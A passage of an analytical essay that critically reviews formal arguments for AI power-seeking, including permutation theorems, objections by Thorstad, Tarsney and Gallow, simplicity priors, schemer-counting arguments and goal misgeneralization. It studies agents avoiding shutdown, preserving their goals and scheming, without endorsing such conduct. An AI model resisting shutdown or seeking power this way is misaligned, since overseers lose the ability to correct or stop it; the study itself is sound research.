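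Where the orbit theorems apply, no goal favours the smaller option under every rearrangement of its utilities. A goal that favours shutdown, for example, has a counterpart that uses the same utilities in a different order and favours staying on. Whether a designer could end up with the counterpart by mistake depends on how people specify goals. A designer could easily swap two numbers in a short table, but is unlikely to exchange the rewards of millions of pairs of states by accident.

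### How the majority grows with the number of options

The definition of "most" guarantees only half of each orbit, but the candy problem gives 2/3 because two swaps are available. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a 2021 post by Turner, generalizes this. If the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit, which is more than 99.9% when n is 1,000.

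Suppose dying leads to 2 final states and living leads to 51. The larger set contains 25 complete copies of the smaller one, so living is best for at least 25/26 of the orbit. Turner conjectured that the leftover state should count too, which would raise the bound slightly to 51/53. When the agent can choose any of the 53 final states and no two have the same utility, each state is best for 1/53 of the orbit by symmetry, so living is best for 51/53.

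These percentages concern one choice at a time, and the majorities on different choices may consist of different goals. If 2/3 of an orbit favours waiting in one problem and 2/3 favours it in another, as little as 1/3 may favour waiting in both. Turner argues that survival is an exception. If 99.99% of an orbit ranks staying alive strictly above death, those same goals favour avoiding death in every situation the agent meets, as long as the outcomes each goal ranks above death remain within reach. An agent that has permanently lost its chance at those outcomes may prefer to die.

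### Agents that don't maximize anything

Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of each choice. The procedure is retargetable if some permutation turns every parameter that makes a smaller set of options more likely to be chosen into one that makes a larger set more likely.

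The quantitative result requires n such permutations. No two may produce the same parameter, and every parameter they produce must be allowed. Each orbit then contains at least n times as many members that favour the larger set as members that favour the smaller one.

The table shows how this works in the candy problem for four kinds of agent. The maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimizer picks the one with the lowest. The noisy agent chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to that outcome's utility. The satisficer picks at random from the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

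| Utilities (candy, chocolate, hug) | Maximizer waits | Minimizer waits | Noisy agent waits | Satisficer waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

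The averages agree because each procedure's choice depends on the outcomes' utilities and not on their names. Averaged over all six ways to assign the utilities, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being chosen. But the satisficer strictly favours waiting for only two of the six goals and is evenly split for the rest. It still meets the definition because no goal in the orbit makes it favour the candy.

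An agent that always takes the candy, whatever its utilities, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The condition about allowed parameters would also fail if designers could guarantee that every reward function they might write ranked shutdown first, because permuting one to rank another outcome first would give a reward function that isn't allowed.

Choosing outcomes at random also differs from choosing actions at random. To reach a randomly chosen final screen in Pac-Man, an agent will usually have to avoid the nearest ghost, whereas an agent that presses buttons at random will probably die early. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

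"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" also examines Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If an agent's goals assign values to first moves and no two values are equal, 4/5 of each orbit favours a fatal move. If its goals instead assign values to the screen it will see after 1,000 steps, most of each orbit favours the ladder, because an agent that climbs down can reach far more screens. The same theorem therefore implies that most goals favour dying if we permute the values of first moves, and surviving if we permute the values of screens.

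For trained agents, the result also depends on what training can make the agent do. Turner and Tadepalli say that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whichever items they reward. Its training isn't retargetable toward the other rooms, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to leave. But if an algorithm that explores several rooms trains an agent to stay in the first room for a key, swapping the reward values of keys and swords can produce an agent that leaves to find a sword.

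From this they infer that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will tend to train agents that seek power. The first inference is plausible, since people want training methods that work for many tasks. The second again depends on how people specify rewards. In this game, designers might reward four kinds of item, which gives at most 24 ways to rearrange the rewards. Permuting the rewards of all possible screens gives vastly more, but nearly all of those arrangements would look like noise, and nobody could write most of them down. A result that holds for most of this larger set may therefore not hold for most of the smaller one.

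### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives a goal for the two-room example that favours shutdown. It assigns 3 to the shutdown state, 2 to each of the further states on the left, 1 to each of those on the right and 0 to everything else. These values can be rearranged among the states in 1,680 ways, which make up the goal's orbit. If the agent maximizes its average reward, shutdown is strictly best for 321 of them, or about 19%.

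Thorstad asks why this percentage should matter to anyone who has to deal with the agent. The agent acts on its actual goal, so the other 1,679 are relevant only if it could easily have had one of them instead. He compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 give a crime the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making him any more likely to commit one.

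This is a good objection to treating an orbit as a list of goals the agent might easily have had. Turner made a related concession in the comments under *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, saying he made no claims about which variants people are likely to specify. But Thorstad goes further, and thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but it is a prediction about training, and the permutation argument's failure to predict an agent's goals isn't evidence for it.

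He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might only count sheep. Suppose Dreamland had 100 states, the agent could move freely between them or stay in any one, and it maximized its average reward. Entering Dreamland would then be best for at least 96% of goals under any permutation-invariant measure without ties, so the theorems would predict that most agents enter it.

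Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept the prediction, but then designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, as it would a single shutdown state. Then we can no longer predict the agent's preference from the number of states, and the original argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown loses its support.

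The second reply requires a smaller concession than he suggests. We can group outcomes that an agent has no reason to distinguish, as we did with the candy wrappers, and permute only the groups. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, and most goals in the orbit favour avoiding it as long as there are several outcomes outside it that differ in ways the agent might care about. That assumption is reasonable for the real world, but it concerns what agents care about, so people who make it can no longer say that the result follows from the structure of the environment alone.

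Even if most agents avoid shutdown, they won't necessarily disempower people. Thorstad points out that the theorems are compatible with an agent that wants to keep running so that it can save the whales. He also cites Gallow's argument that removing humans might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. The two-room example contains no people, so it can't show whether keeping options open would require harming them.

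### What Turner withdrew

Turner came to regret how he had presented all of this work, including the results on histories. In a note added to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* in May 2023, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His two main reasons were that reward functions aren't goals and that real-world policies aren't optimal. During training, rewards determine how an algorithm changes the network, and the resulting agent may pursue something other than reward, or nothing in particular.

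In 2024 he also stopped endorsing a companion post on the orbit theorems. He still considered its technical explanations correct but thought its speculation was wrong. The post had presented the theory as the start of a formal account of why AI is difficult to align and why failing to align it could be disastrous.

He didn't withdraw the theorems, and his reasons for withdrawing the wider claims don't affect them. The permutation argument compares utility functions and doesn't depend on where an agent's utility function comes from. If we know an agent maximizes its average utility, and a permutation-invariant measure describes our uncertainty about its goal, we should still expect the agent to avoid a dead end with only one outcome when several others are available.

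Turner's change of mind matters for a different inference, the one from most reward functions people could write to most agents training would produce. The retargetability argument doesn't assume that agents are optimal, and Turner's 2023 note recommends Turner and Tadepalli's paper for a more realistic treatment of rewards. They speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Researchers could test part of this in simulated environments by permuting the rewards, training new agents and checking whether what the agents pursue changes to match.

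## Testing rankings of situations by power

The permutation argument compares two options in a single choice. The claim that agents seek power needs something more general, a ranking of situations such that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations. Dominance ranks very few pairs, because nearly every choice rules something out. Permutation invariance ranks more, but for many pairs, which situation ranks higher still depends on which permutation-invariant measure is used.

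### Ignoring which outcomes an agent can reach

Someone who can get candy or chocolate seems to have as much power as someone who can get chocolate or a hug, although neither menu contains the other. Tarsney therefore compares sets of lotteries after permuting the outcomes. A strong position gives at least as much power as a weak one if some permutation turns every lottery in the weak position into one that the strong position offers. Under Tarsney's Proposition 3, a randomly generated agent is then at least as likely to choose the strong position as the weak one. (The allowed measures are permutation-invariant, have full support and give total indifference probability zero.)

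The agent may be no more likely to choose the strong position, even if that position offers extra lotteries. Suppose going up gives the agent candy with probability 1/2, chocolate with probability 1/3 and a hug with probability 1/6. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries. One has probability 1/3 of candy and 1/2 of chocolate, the other has probability 1/6 of candy and 2/3 of chocolate, and both have probability 1/6 of a hug. Swapping candy and chocolate turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down gives strictly more power. But since the hug is equally likely in all three lotteries, agents that prefer candy to chocolate go up and agents that prefer chocolate to candy go down, and the two groups are equally common.

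Proposition 4 guarantees a majority by requiring the permuted lotteries to lie in the interior of the strong position's set. For example, suppose the weak position gives candy with probability 0.5, chocolate with 0.3 and a hug with 0.2. The strong position swaps the probabilities of candy and chocolate, then lets the agent move up to 0.01 of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers chocolate to candy chooses the strong position. So does an agent that prefers candy by less than 5% of the utility gap between its best and worst outcomes. If utilities are independent and uniform, 51.7% of agents choose the strong position.

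However, both propositions need a restriction that Tarsney doesn't impose. They hold if the permutation only swaps pairs of outcomes, but can fail if it cycles three. Suppose one lottery gives candy 1/2, chocolate 1/3 and a hug 1/6, and another gives candy 1/6, chocolate 1/2 and a hug 1/3. Moving each probability along by one place turns the first lottery into the second, so Tarsney's definition gives them equal power, and Proposition 3 implies that agents choose between them at even odds. But an agent prefers the first lottery exactly when candy's utility is above the average of the other two. This is the same condition as in the earlier choice between candy and a coin flip, where the share of goals that favour candy can be anything strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

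Tarsney's proof assumes that a set of lotteries and its permuted version are equally likely to contain the agent's favourite. That follows if applying the permutation twice restores the original, as with a swap, because the permutation then turns each set into the other. For other permutations the assumption can fail, and the problem remains in the interior. If an agent who chose the second lottery could also move a tiny amount of probability, Proposition 4 would imply that most agents would choose it, yet about 63% would choose the first under the mirror image of the tenth-power measure. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem because their theorems allow only permutations that swap pairs.

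### Two raffles with ten prizes

Even with this restriction, many pairs of situations remain unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no complete ranking predicts choices under all the allowed measures. The proof uses two situations, which we can describe as raffles with the same ten prizes.

- In the veto raffle, the agent removes one prize and then wins one of the other nine, each with probability 1/9.
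- In the bonus raffle, the agent raises the probability of one prize to 3/12, and the other nine have probability 1/12 each.

Suppose an agent values one prize at 0 and each of the others at 1. Its expected utility is 1 from the veto raffle and 11/12 from the bonus raffle, so it chooses the veto raffle. If it instead values one prize at 1 and each of the others at 0, its expected utility is 1/9 from the veto raffle and 1/4 from the bonus raffle, so it chooses the bonus raffle.

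We can build a permutation-invariant measure from either kind of agent by picking the special prize at random. These measures don't have full support, but we can fix that by giving each one 99% of the weight and independent uniform utilities the other 1%. At least 99% of agents then choose the veto raffle under one measure, and at least 99% choose the bonus raffle under the other. A complete ranking has to put one raffle above the other or rank them equally, and in every case its prediction is wrong under at least one of these measures.

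For other goals, the agent will remove its least favourite prize or boost its favourite. The veto raffle has the higher expected utility exactly when the average utility of the ten prizes is more than 60% of the way from the worst to the best. Assuming that the prizes' utilities are independent doesn't determine which raffle is better for most goals, as the middle three rows of this table show.

| How each prize gets its utility | Share of agents that choose the veto raffle |
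|---|---|
| One random prize gets 0 and the rest get 1 | 100% |
| 1 minus the tenth power of a uniform number | over 99% |
| A uniform number between 0 and 1 | about 11% |
| The tenth power of a uniform number | under 1% |
| One random prize gets 1 and the rest get 0 | 0% |

Tarsney explains the reversal by distinguishing agents that are easy to please from those that are hard to please. For an easy-to-please agent, most outcomes are nearly as good as the best, so it mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones. For a hard-to-please agent, most outcomes are nearly as bad as the worst, so it wants to make the few good ones more likely. Avoiding bad outcomes and making good ones more likely are both kinds of power, and neither is simply more power than the other.

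Giving every situation a number doesn't avoid this problem. Tarsney considers a formula that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give that set. The result is about 0.56 for the veto raffle and 0.58 for the bonus raffle. The formula reasonably describes control over events, but its prediction is wrong for a population that is easy to please.

We could try to exclude such populations by requiring that agents are as likely to be easy to please as hard to please. More exactly, the measure would have to stay the same when we turn every goal upside down, so that the best outcome becomes the worst. The comparison of the raffles then favours the bonus or, at worst, is a tie. If a goal's average is more than 60% of the way up, turning the goal over puts it less than 40% of the way up, so at most half of goals can favour the veto.

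The rankings of other pairs still reverse. Tarsney also contrasts agents whose utilities cluster together, with a few outliers, with agents whose utilities are mostly near the top or the bottom. Suppose an agent can either pick five of ten prizes and win one of them at random, or give its favourite a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/18. If it values five prizes at 1 and five at 0, picking five has an expected utility of 1 and boosting its favourite has 0.72. If it values one prize at 1, one at 0 and eight at 1/2, picking five has an expected utility of 0.6 and boosting its favourite has 0.72. Both kinds of goal keep their form when we swap high and low utilities, so the extra requirement doesn't determine which kind to expect.

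### Average power and what most agents choose

Once we fix a measure, we can rank every situation by average power (the best achievable result, averaged over goals). But the ranking doesn't always match what most agents do, even under the measure used to calculate it. Turner and colleagues give an example with independent uniform rewards in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal for only 1/3 of goals.

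A choice between two roads gives nearly the same figures. The long road leads to a shop with candy, chocolate and hugs, and the short road leads to a shop with only chocolate and hugs. If the utilities of the items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the shop with three items gives more power. But if taking the long road slightly lowers every agent's utility, the 2/3 of agents that like chocolate or hugs best take the short road.

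Turner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between a mean and a median. The long road is slightly worse for 2/3 of goals and better by 1/4 on average for the other 1/3, so its mean advantage is about 1/12 and its median advantage is slightly negative. The mean includes how much each agent gains, but a prediction about what most agents choose depends only on which road each one prefers.

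The mean also depends on how we compare different agents' utilities. Suppose 60% of agents dislike one random prize and 40% like only one. Most choose the veto raffle, but the bonus raffle has the higher average, 0.650 against 0.644. If we halve the utilities of the agents that like only one prize, the averages become 0.600 for the bonus raffle and 0.622 for the veto raffle. This reverses the power ranking, even though halving an agent's utilities doesn't change any of its choices.

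The mean and the majority agree at some forks. Turner and colleagues show that when two roads lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and their theorem about such patterns applies, the larger set tends both to give more power and to be optimal. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. In the example with two roads, the sets overlap, so a shortcut can be more attractive than a position with more options.

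How much power a situation gives also depends on what the agent knows how to do. In another of their examples, one room leads to two final states that are both easy to find. A second room leads to three, but to reach two of them the agent has to find one exact action among 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards, an all-knowing agent has power 3/4 in the second room and 2/3 in the first. An agent that has found only the easy final states can expect 1/2 from the second room, so the first room gives that agent more power.

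### Gallow's even odds

Gallow instead requires that every world have the same expected utility, that each world's utility be as likely to fall a given distance above this mean as below it, and that the utilities of different worlds be independent. Some worlds' utilities may vary more than others', so the measure needn't be permutation-invariant. But these conditions rule out measures on which most agents are easy to please or most are hard to please.

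By Gallow's Proposition 3, an agent with such a random goal is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse in any one-off decision. Gallow's proof is technical, but a shorter one replaces each utility with the number equally far on the other side of the mean. This reverses every preference between two acts but leaves the measure unchanged, so the two preferences are equally likely. Candy, for example, now beats the coin flip for exactly half of goals.

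If there are only two acts, each is best half the time, so there is no bias. With three, an act must beat both rivals at once to be best, and even odds against each rival don't determine how often it does. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another to one of two worlds, and the third to one of four, with equal chances within each gamble. All seven worlds are different, and their utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The certain act is then best for 38% of goals, the two-way gamble for 33% and the four-way gamble for 29%.

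Averaging over worlds brings a gamble's expected utility closer to the mean. The certain act is therefore more often very good and more often very bad. An agent has to choose only one act, so a very bad one does no more harm than one that narrowly loses. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability it gives each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. If utilities are normal, an act's chance of being best rises with this number. (This is Proposition 4, and it assumes a grand-world decision, in which different acts never lead to the same world.)

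Gallow's Proposition 5 limits the bias. In a grand-world decision with n acts, every act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. Gallow also doubts that the bias favours the things on Bostrom's list, because an agent that makes itself smarter may be less able to predict its own later choices, and the outcome of an attempt to eliminate humans may depend on how they respond.

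Decisions in sequence produce a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent sees five prizes on successive days and each day can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If utilities are independent and identically distributed, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes, but only 1/5 of agents take the first one. Likewise, in the raffles, an agent with independent uniform utilities is equally likely to prefer removing a particular prize or boosting a particular prize, yet about 89% of agents choose the bonus raffle. As in the candy problem, the even odds apply to complete plans, not to first moves.

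A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most two rounds and independent normal utilities, pulling the trigger in the first round is the better choice under 64% of goals. This is because pulling the trigger leaves two plans open, while the safe option is a single plan, and because death has the same average utility as survival under this measure. Few people would expect real agents to value death this way, which is a reason to doubt that the measure predicts their behaviour.

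### Keeping the same goals

Gallow finds some support for goal-preservation. Suppose an agent will later choose between candy and chocolate, but it can change its desires now so that it will certainly choose candy. If it cares only about which sweet it gets, keeping its desires is never worse and is better for the half of goals that favour chocolate. If it also cares about whether its desires change, it compares getting candy with changed desires against getting the better of candy and chocolate with its original desires. This has the same structure as the original candy problem, so keeping its desires is best for 2/3 of goals if the utilities are independent and identically distributed.

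In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the usual argument for goal-preservation. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to your ends) from ends-rationality (choosing your ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. Suppose an agent wants to have chocolate tomorrow, but tonight it switches to wanting a hug instead. It won't pursue chocolate tomorrow, but by then it will no longer have that goal, so Southan, Ward and Semler see no failure of means-rationality.

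The agent still wants chocolate tonight, when it decides to switch goals. Whether switching is a mistake depends on what its utility function rewards. Suppose it has a 90% chance of getting chocolate if it keeps its goal and a 10% chance if it switches, and that after switching it would have a 95% chance of getting a hug. If its utility is 1 for getting chocolate and 0 otherwise, keeping the goal has an expected utility of 0.9 and switching has 0.1. If its utility is instead 1 for getting whatever it wants at the time, the expected utility of switching rises to 0.95, while that of keeping the goal stays at 0.9.

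So Southan, Ward and Semler seem right that having a goal doesn't always give an agent a reason to keep it. But an agent that uses its present goal to judge every future, including futures in which it wants something else, usually does have such a reason. Gallow's figure of 2/3 is for agents of this kind, though Gallow also describes one that wants to press a button that changes its desires. How often real agents will judge the future by their present goals depends on how people build them.

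### When similar worlds have similar utilities

Gallow's independence condition is hard to defend as a description of real goals, because an agent that loves a world with a million paperclips probably also likes a world with a million and one. A commenter on Gallow's draft proposed replacing independence with a Gaussian process, which draws all the utilities from a joint normal distribution and can give more similar worlds more strongly correlated utilities.

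The odds between two acts stay even after this change. The argument from turning goals upside down depends on the whole distribution being symmetric about the mean, and a Gaussian process with the same mean everywhere has this symmetry. Correlation alone doesn't affect the biases either. If every pair of worlds is equally correlated, the shared part of the utilities raises or lowers the value of every act by the same amount, so no choice changes.

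Uneven correlations between utilities can strengthen or weaken the biases. In the example about changing desires, getting candy with new desires is similar to getting candy with old ones. If the utilities of these two outcomes have a correlation of 0.8 and chocolate's utility is independent of both, the share of goals that favour keeping the old desires rises from 67% to 71%. If instead the correlation of 0.8 is between the candy and chocolate that the agent could get with its old desires, the share falls to 57%, because having both available is worth less.

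The bias against leaving things to chance gets weaker when a gamble's results are alike. A coin flip between two nearly identical worlds has almost the same spread of expected utility as a certain outcome. Gallow's minimum chance that each act is chosen can also disappear. Suppose three acts set a dial to 0, 5 and 10, and every agent wants the dial either as high or as low as possible. No agent sets the dial to 5, although Proposition 5 would give that act at least a 25% chance of being chosen if the utilities were independent.

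Similarity matters most for an example from the discussion of Gallow's draft. A commenter described an agent that can make small edits to a list of numbers representing the state of the world, or first improve its technology so that later edits are larger. The commenter thought nearly all random goals would favour improving the technology, whether drawn from a Gaussian process or any other high-entropy distribution. Gallow replied that two biases compete here, because more plans may begin with the improvement but those plans may leave more to chance. The commenter then removed both effects by making the world predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

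In that version, the answer depends on whether similar worlds have similar utilities. If each complete history's utility is drawn independently from the same distribution, no more goals favour improving the technology than any other first move, because larger edits lead to different histories but not to more of them. The same result holds for the pixel agent's action log.

Suppose the agent cares about a single number that starts at 0, and it has 100 steps. Small edits change the number by 0.01, so it can reach 1 in either direction. If the agent spends one step on technology and then makes edits of 0.1, it can reach 9.9. Every agent that wants the number as high or as low as possible improves its technology first, but an agent that wants the number to be exactly 0.05 doesn't. So valuing similar worlds similarly strengthens the case for acquiring technology when utility keeps rising or falling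 over long distances, but not when agents have targets close to where they started. We can't use symmetry between outcomes to determine which of these goals is more common.

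## Replacing symmetry with simplicity or training

We can't use symmetry between outcomes to determine whether agents more often want to make a number as high as possible or keep it close to where it started. To answer that, we need a measure that favours some goals over others, and a reason for favouring them. One possible reason is that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones. Another is that a training process produces some goals more often than others.

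### Goals as short programs

To build a simplicity prior, we choose a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and feed it bits from fair coin flips. A goal's probability is the chance that the bits form a program that computes it, after we discard sequences that don't produce a goal. Any particular 100-bit program has a 1 in 2^100 chance of coming up, and any particular 110-bit program is 1,024 times less likely. Goals with short programs therefore get far more weight than goals that need long ones, and goals that no program can compute get zero probability.

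*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the choice of universal machine as a big open question, but an invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. Suppose a translator of c bits lets one machine run programs written for another. A goal with an n-bit program on the second machine then has a program of at most n + c bits on the first, which lowers its probability by at most a factor of 2^c. Translators exist in both directions, so changing the machine changes each goal's probability by at most a constant factor that is the same for every goal.

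The same sets of goals therefore have probability zero on every universal machine. The odds between two goals of very different complexity also stay roughly the same. If one goal's shortest program is 1,000 bits longer than another's, and the translator in each direction takes 100 bits, the gap on the other machine is at least 800 bits. But a translator of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes, would allow a goal's probability to differ between machines by a factor of about 10^301.

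A majority can disappear with a much shorter translator. Suppose waiting is best for 2/3 of goals in the candy problem under some machine's simplicity prior. We can build a new machine that outputs a goal ranking candy first if its first input bit is 1, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as the old machine would. At least half the probability now goes to that one goal, and waiting's share falls to 1/3 or less. The translator is a single bit, because the new machine runs any old program with a 0 in front of it. If old programs instead need ten 0s in front, and every other sequence outputs the goal that ranks candy first, waiting's share falls below 0.1%.

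Leike and Hutter use a similar trick on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable way of behaving, they construct a machine for measuring simplicity that makes AIXI expect no further reward if it ever does anything else. AIXI then keeps to that behaviour, even if that means doing nothing, as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from it. The new machine needs only about log2(1/ε) extra bits to run the old machine's programs, or 10 bits if ε is 0.001.

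They say we should consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural one. We could require short translators to and from some reference machine, but then we would have to choose the reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by giving more weight to machines that others can simulate with short translators. Leike and Hutter report that the weights he was looking for don't exist.

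Ray Solomonoff designed these priors in the 1960s for prediction, where the constant matters less. If we use one to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence gets. But a claim about most goals is about the prior itself, so later data can't correct a bad choice of machine.

Weighting goals by simplicity also makes ties common. A goal that gives every outcome the same utility has a very short program on any ordinary machine, so it may be among the most probable goals. The 2/3 figure for waiting assumed that ties have probability zero, as did many of the other results that used symmetry.

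### Turner's bound

Turner proved a weaker claim that has the same form on every machine. In the candy problem, we take a program for a goal that ranks candy first and add code that swaps the utilities of the candy and the chocolate. The longer program computes a goal for which waiting is best. If the extra code takes C bits, the new goal has at least 1/2^C of the old goal's probability. The swap turns different goals into different goals, so the goals that favour waiting have, in total, at least 1/2^C of the total probability of the goals that rank candy first.

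The same reasoning applies wherever the permutation theorems give a swap that turns goals that disfavour keeping options open into goals that favour it. The extra code can be fairly short even in a large environment, because a program can find a suitable swap by trying every permutation of the states and checking the theorem's conditions. With 20 extra bits, the fraction is 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

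Turner couldn't prove that power-seeking goals are the majority, because some machines, such as the one that requires 0s in front of old programs, make the other goals especially easy to express. If that machine requires twenty 0s, waiting's share really is below one in a million, so no guarantee that covers every machine can be much better than this.

Turner nevertheless thinks the bound is several orders of magnitude too low for the cases people care about. The bound counts only the power-seeking goals we get by permuting another goal, although some have short programs of their own. It also uses only one permutation when many may work. In the candy problem, we can also swap the candy with the hug, and if that code is equally short, the guaranteed fraction doubles to about one in 500,000. Turner suspects that a full count would give power-seeking goals a significant share of the probability.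 This is plausible for ordinary machines but remains a guess.

He also called the result reasonable formal evidence that the simplicity prior has malign incentives. The inequality doesn't support that much, because the same argument works in reverse. Swapping candy and chocolate also turns goals that rank chocolate first into goals that rank candy first, so if the swap takes 20 extra bits to describe, the candy-first goals have at least about a millionth of the probability of the chocolate-first goals. The bound does refute the hope that every reasonably simple goal is safe, because for each goal that doesn't favour power there is one that does and is not much more complicated, but it doesn't show which kind is more common.

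### Functions and parameter settings

People build AI systems by training neural networks, not by running random programs. A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so weighting every setting equally is different from weighting every function equally.

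For example, suppose three switches determine what an agent wants. If the first is off, the agent wants candy regardless of the other two. If the first is on, the other two select one of four other sweets. Candy has probability 1/5 if all five goals are equally likely, but 1/2 if all eight switch settings are, because four of them make the agent want candy. Candy gets more settings than any other sweet because it takes only one switch to specify, which leaves the other two free.

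Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied to Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments by saying that counting functions is never sound, and that his own case for expecting schemers counts programs instead. A larger share of endless random bit strings starts with a given short program than with a given long one, because the bits after the program can be anything. The simplicity prior therefore comes from applying indifference to bits instead of goals.

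Hubinger's critics replied that random programs are a poor guide to gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters to reduce its errors. They also pointed to a talk in which he had said there is essentially only one way for a model to share our goals exactly. That makes sense as a count of functions, but uncountably many parameter settings produce identical behavior. Hubinger answered that the talk had presented the argument at a very high level. He added that we should use the prior closest to deep learning that we can still reason about, though it is hard to draw conclusions about something like deception from low-level facts about networks.

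One critic said that the claim that schemers have more parameter settings than honest models is empirical and could easily be false. That seems right. Both sides reject arguments that count functions, so the argument needs an estimate of how much parameter space each kind of model occupies, and nobody in the discussion had one.

Researchers can estimate such volumes for individual networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures how far a trained network's parameters can move in various directions before its outputs change noticeably. It uses these distances to estimate the chance that randomly chosen starting parameters would fall in the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Networks that generalized badly occupied smaller regions than networks that generalized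 well.

This fits what Scherlis and Belrose call the volume hypothesis: among solutions with low training error, gradient descent tends to find those that occupy more of parameter space. They think the strictest version is probably false for real networks. In that version, volume and error alone determine how likely each solution is. Their method might one day help compare goals, but it measures the region around one network, and networks with the same goal could be scattered across many regions.

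Like any volume, volume in parameter space depends on the coordinates, but here the engineers set them when they choose the network's architecture and the distribution of its starting parameters. This makes the measure less arbitrary than a uniform distribution over goals, just as a real agent's inputs are less arbitrary than a made-up list of outcomes.

### Goals that fit the training

We could also keep symmetry but apply it only to the goals that training doesn't rule out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goals as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume the agent ends up with one of these goals, drawn uniformly at random.

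Suppose the agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it could reach from there came up in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of those states, so permuting them produces another compatible goal. Suppose also that the agent can return repeatedly to any of n other states and is patient enough to value doing so. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any of the n states produces a goal that favours carrying on. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour carrying on, which is at least 90% if n is 9.

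This is the permutation argument again, restricted to unseen states. It answers the objection that training rules out most goals, because the goals that remain still favour avoiding shutdown. But the uniform draw is a strong assumption, because it implies that what an agent learned to want in familiar states has no bearing on what it wants in new ones. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

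Their own example of compatible goals, the video game CoinRun, suggests otherwise. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit the training perfectly, as do countless reward functions that assign arbitrary values to the new levels. An agent with one of those arbitrary goals would have headed somewhere arbitrary, but these agents carried over a simple pattern from training.

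The pattern depended on small details of the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

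*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about such cases. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels, and training stops once an agent is within 1% of the best possible average score. An agent that always heads for the end can pass, because it loses points only in that 1% of levels. The theorem shows that training permits such an agent, but not how often training would produce one. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the end in a small share of levels helped a great deal, so training may permit such an agent but seldom produce it.

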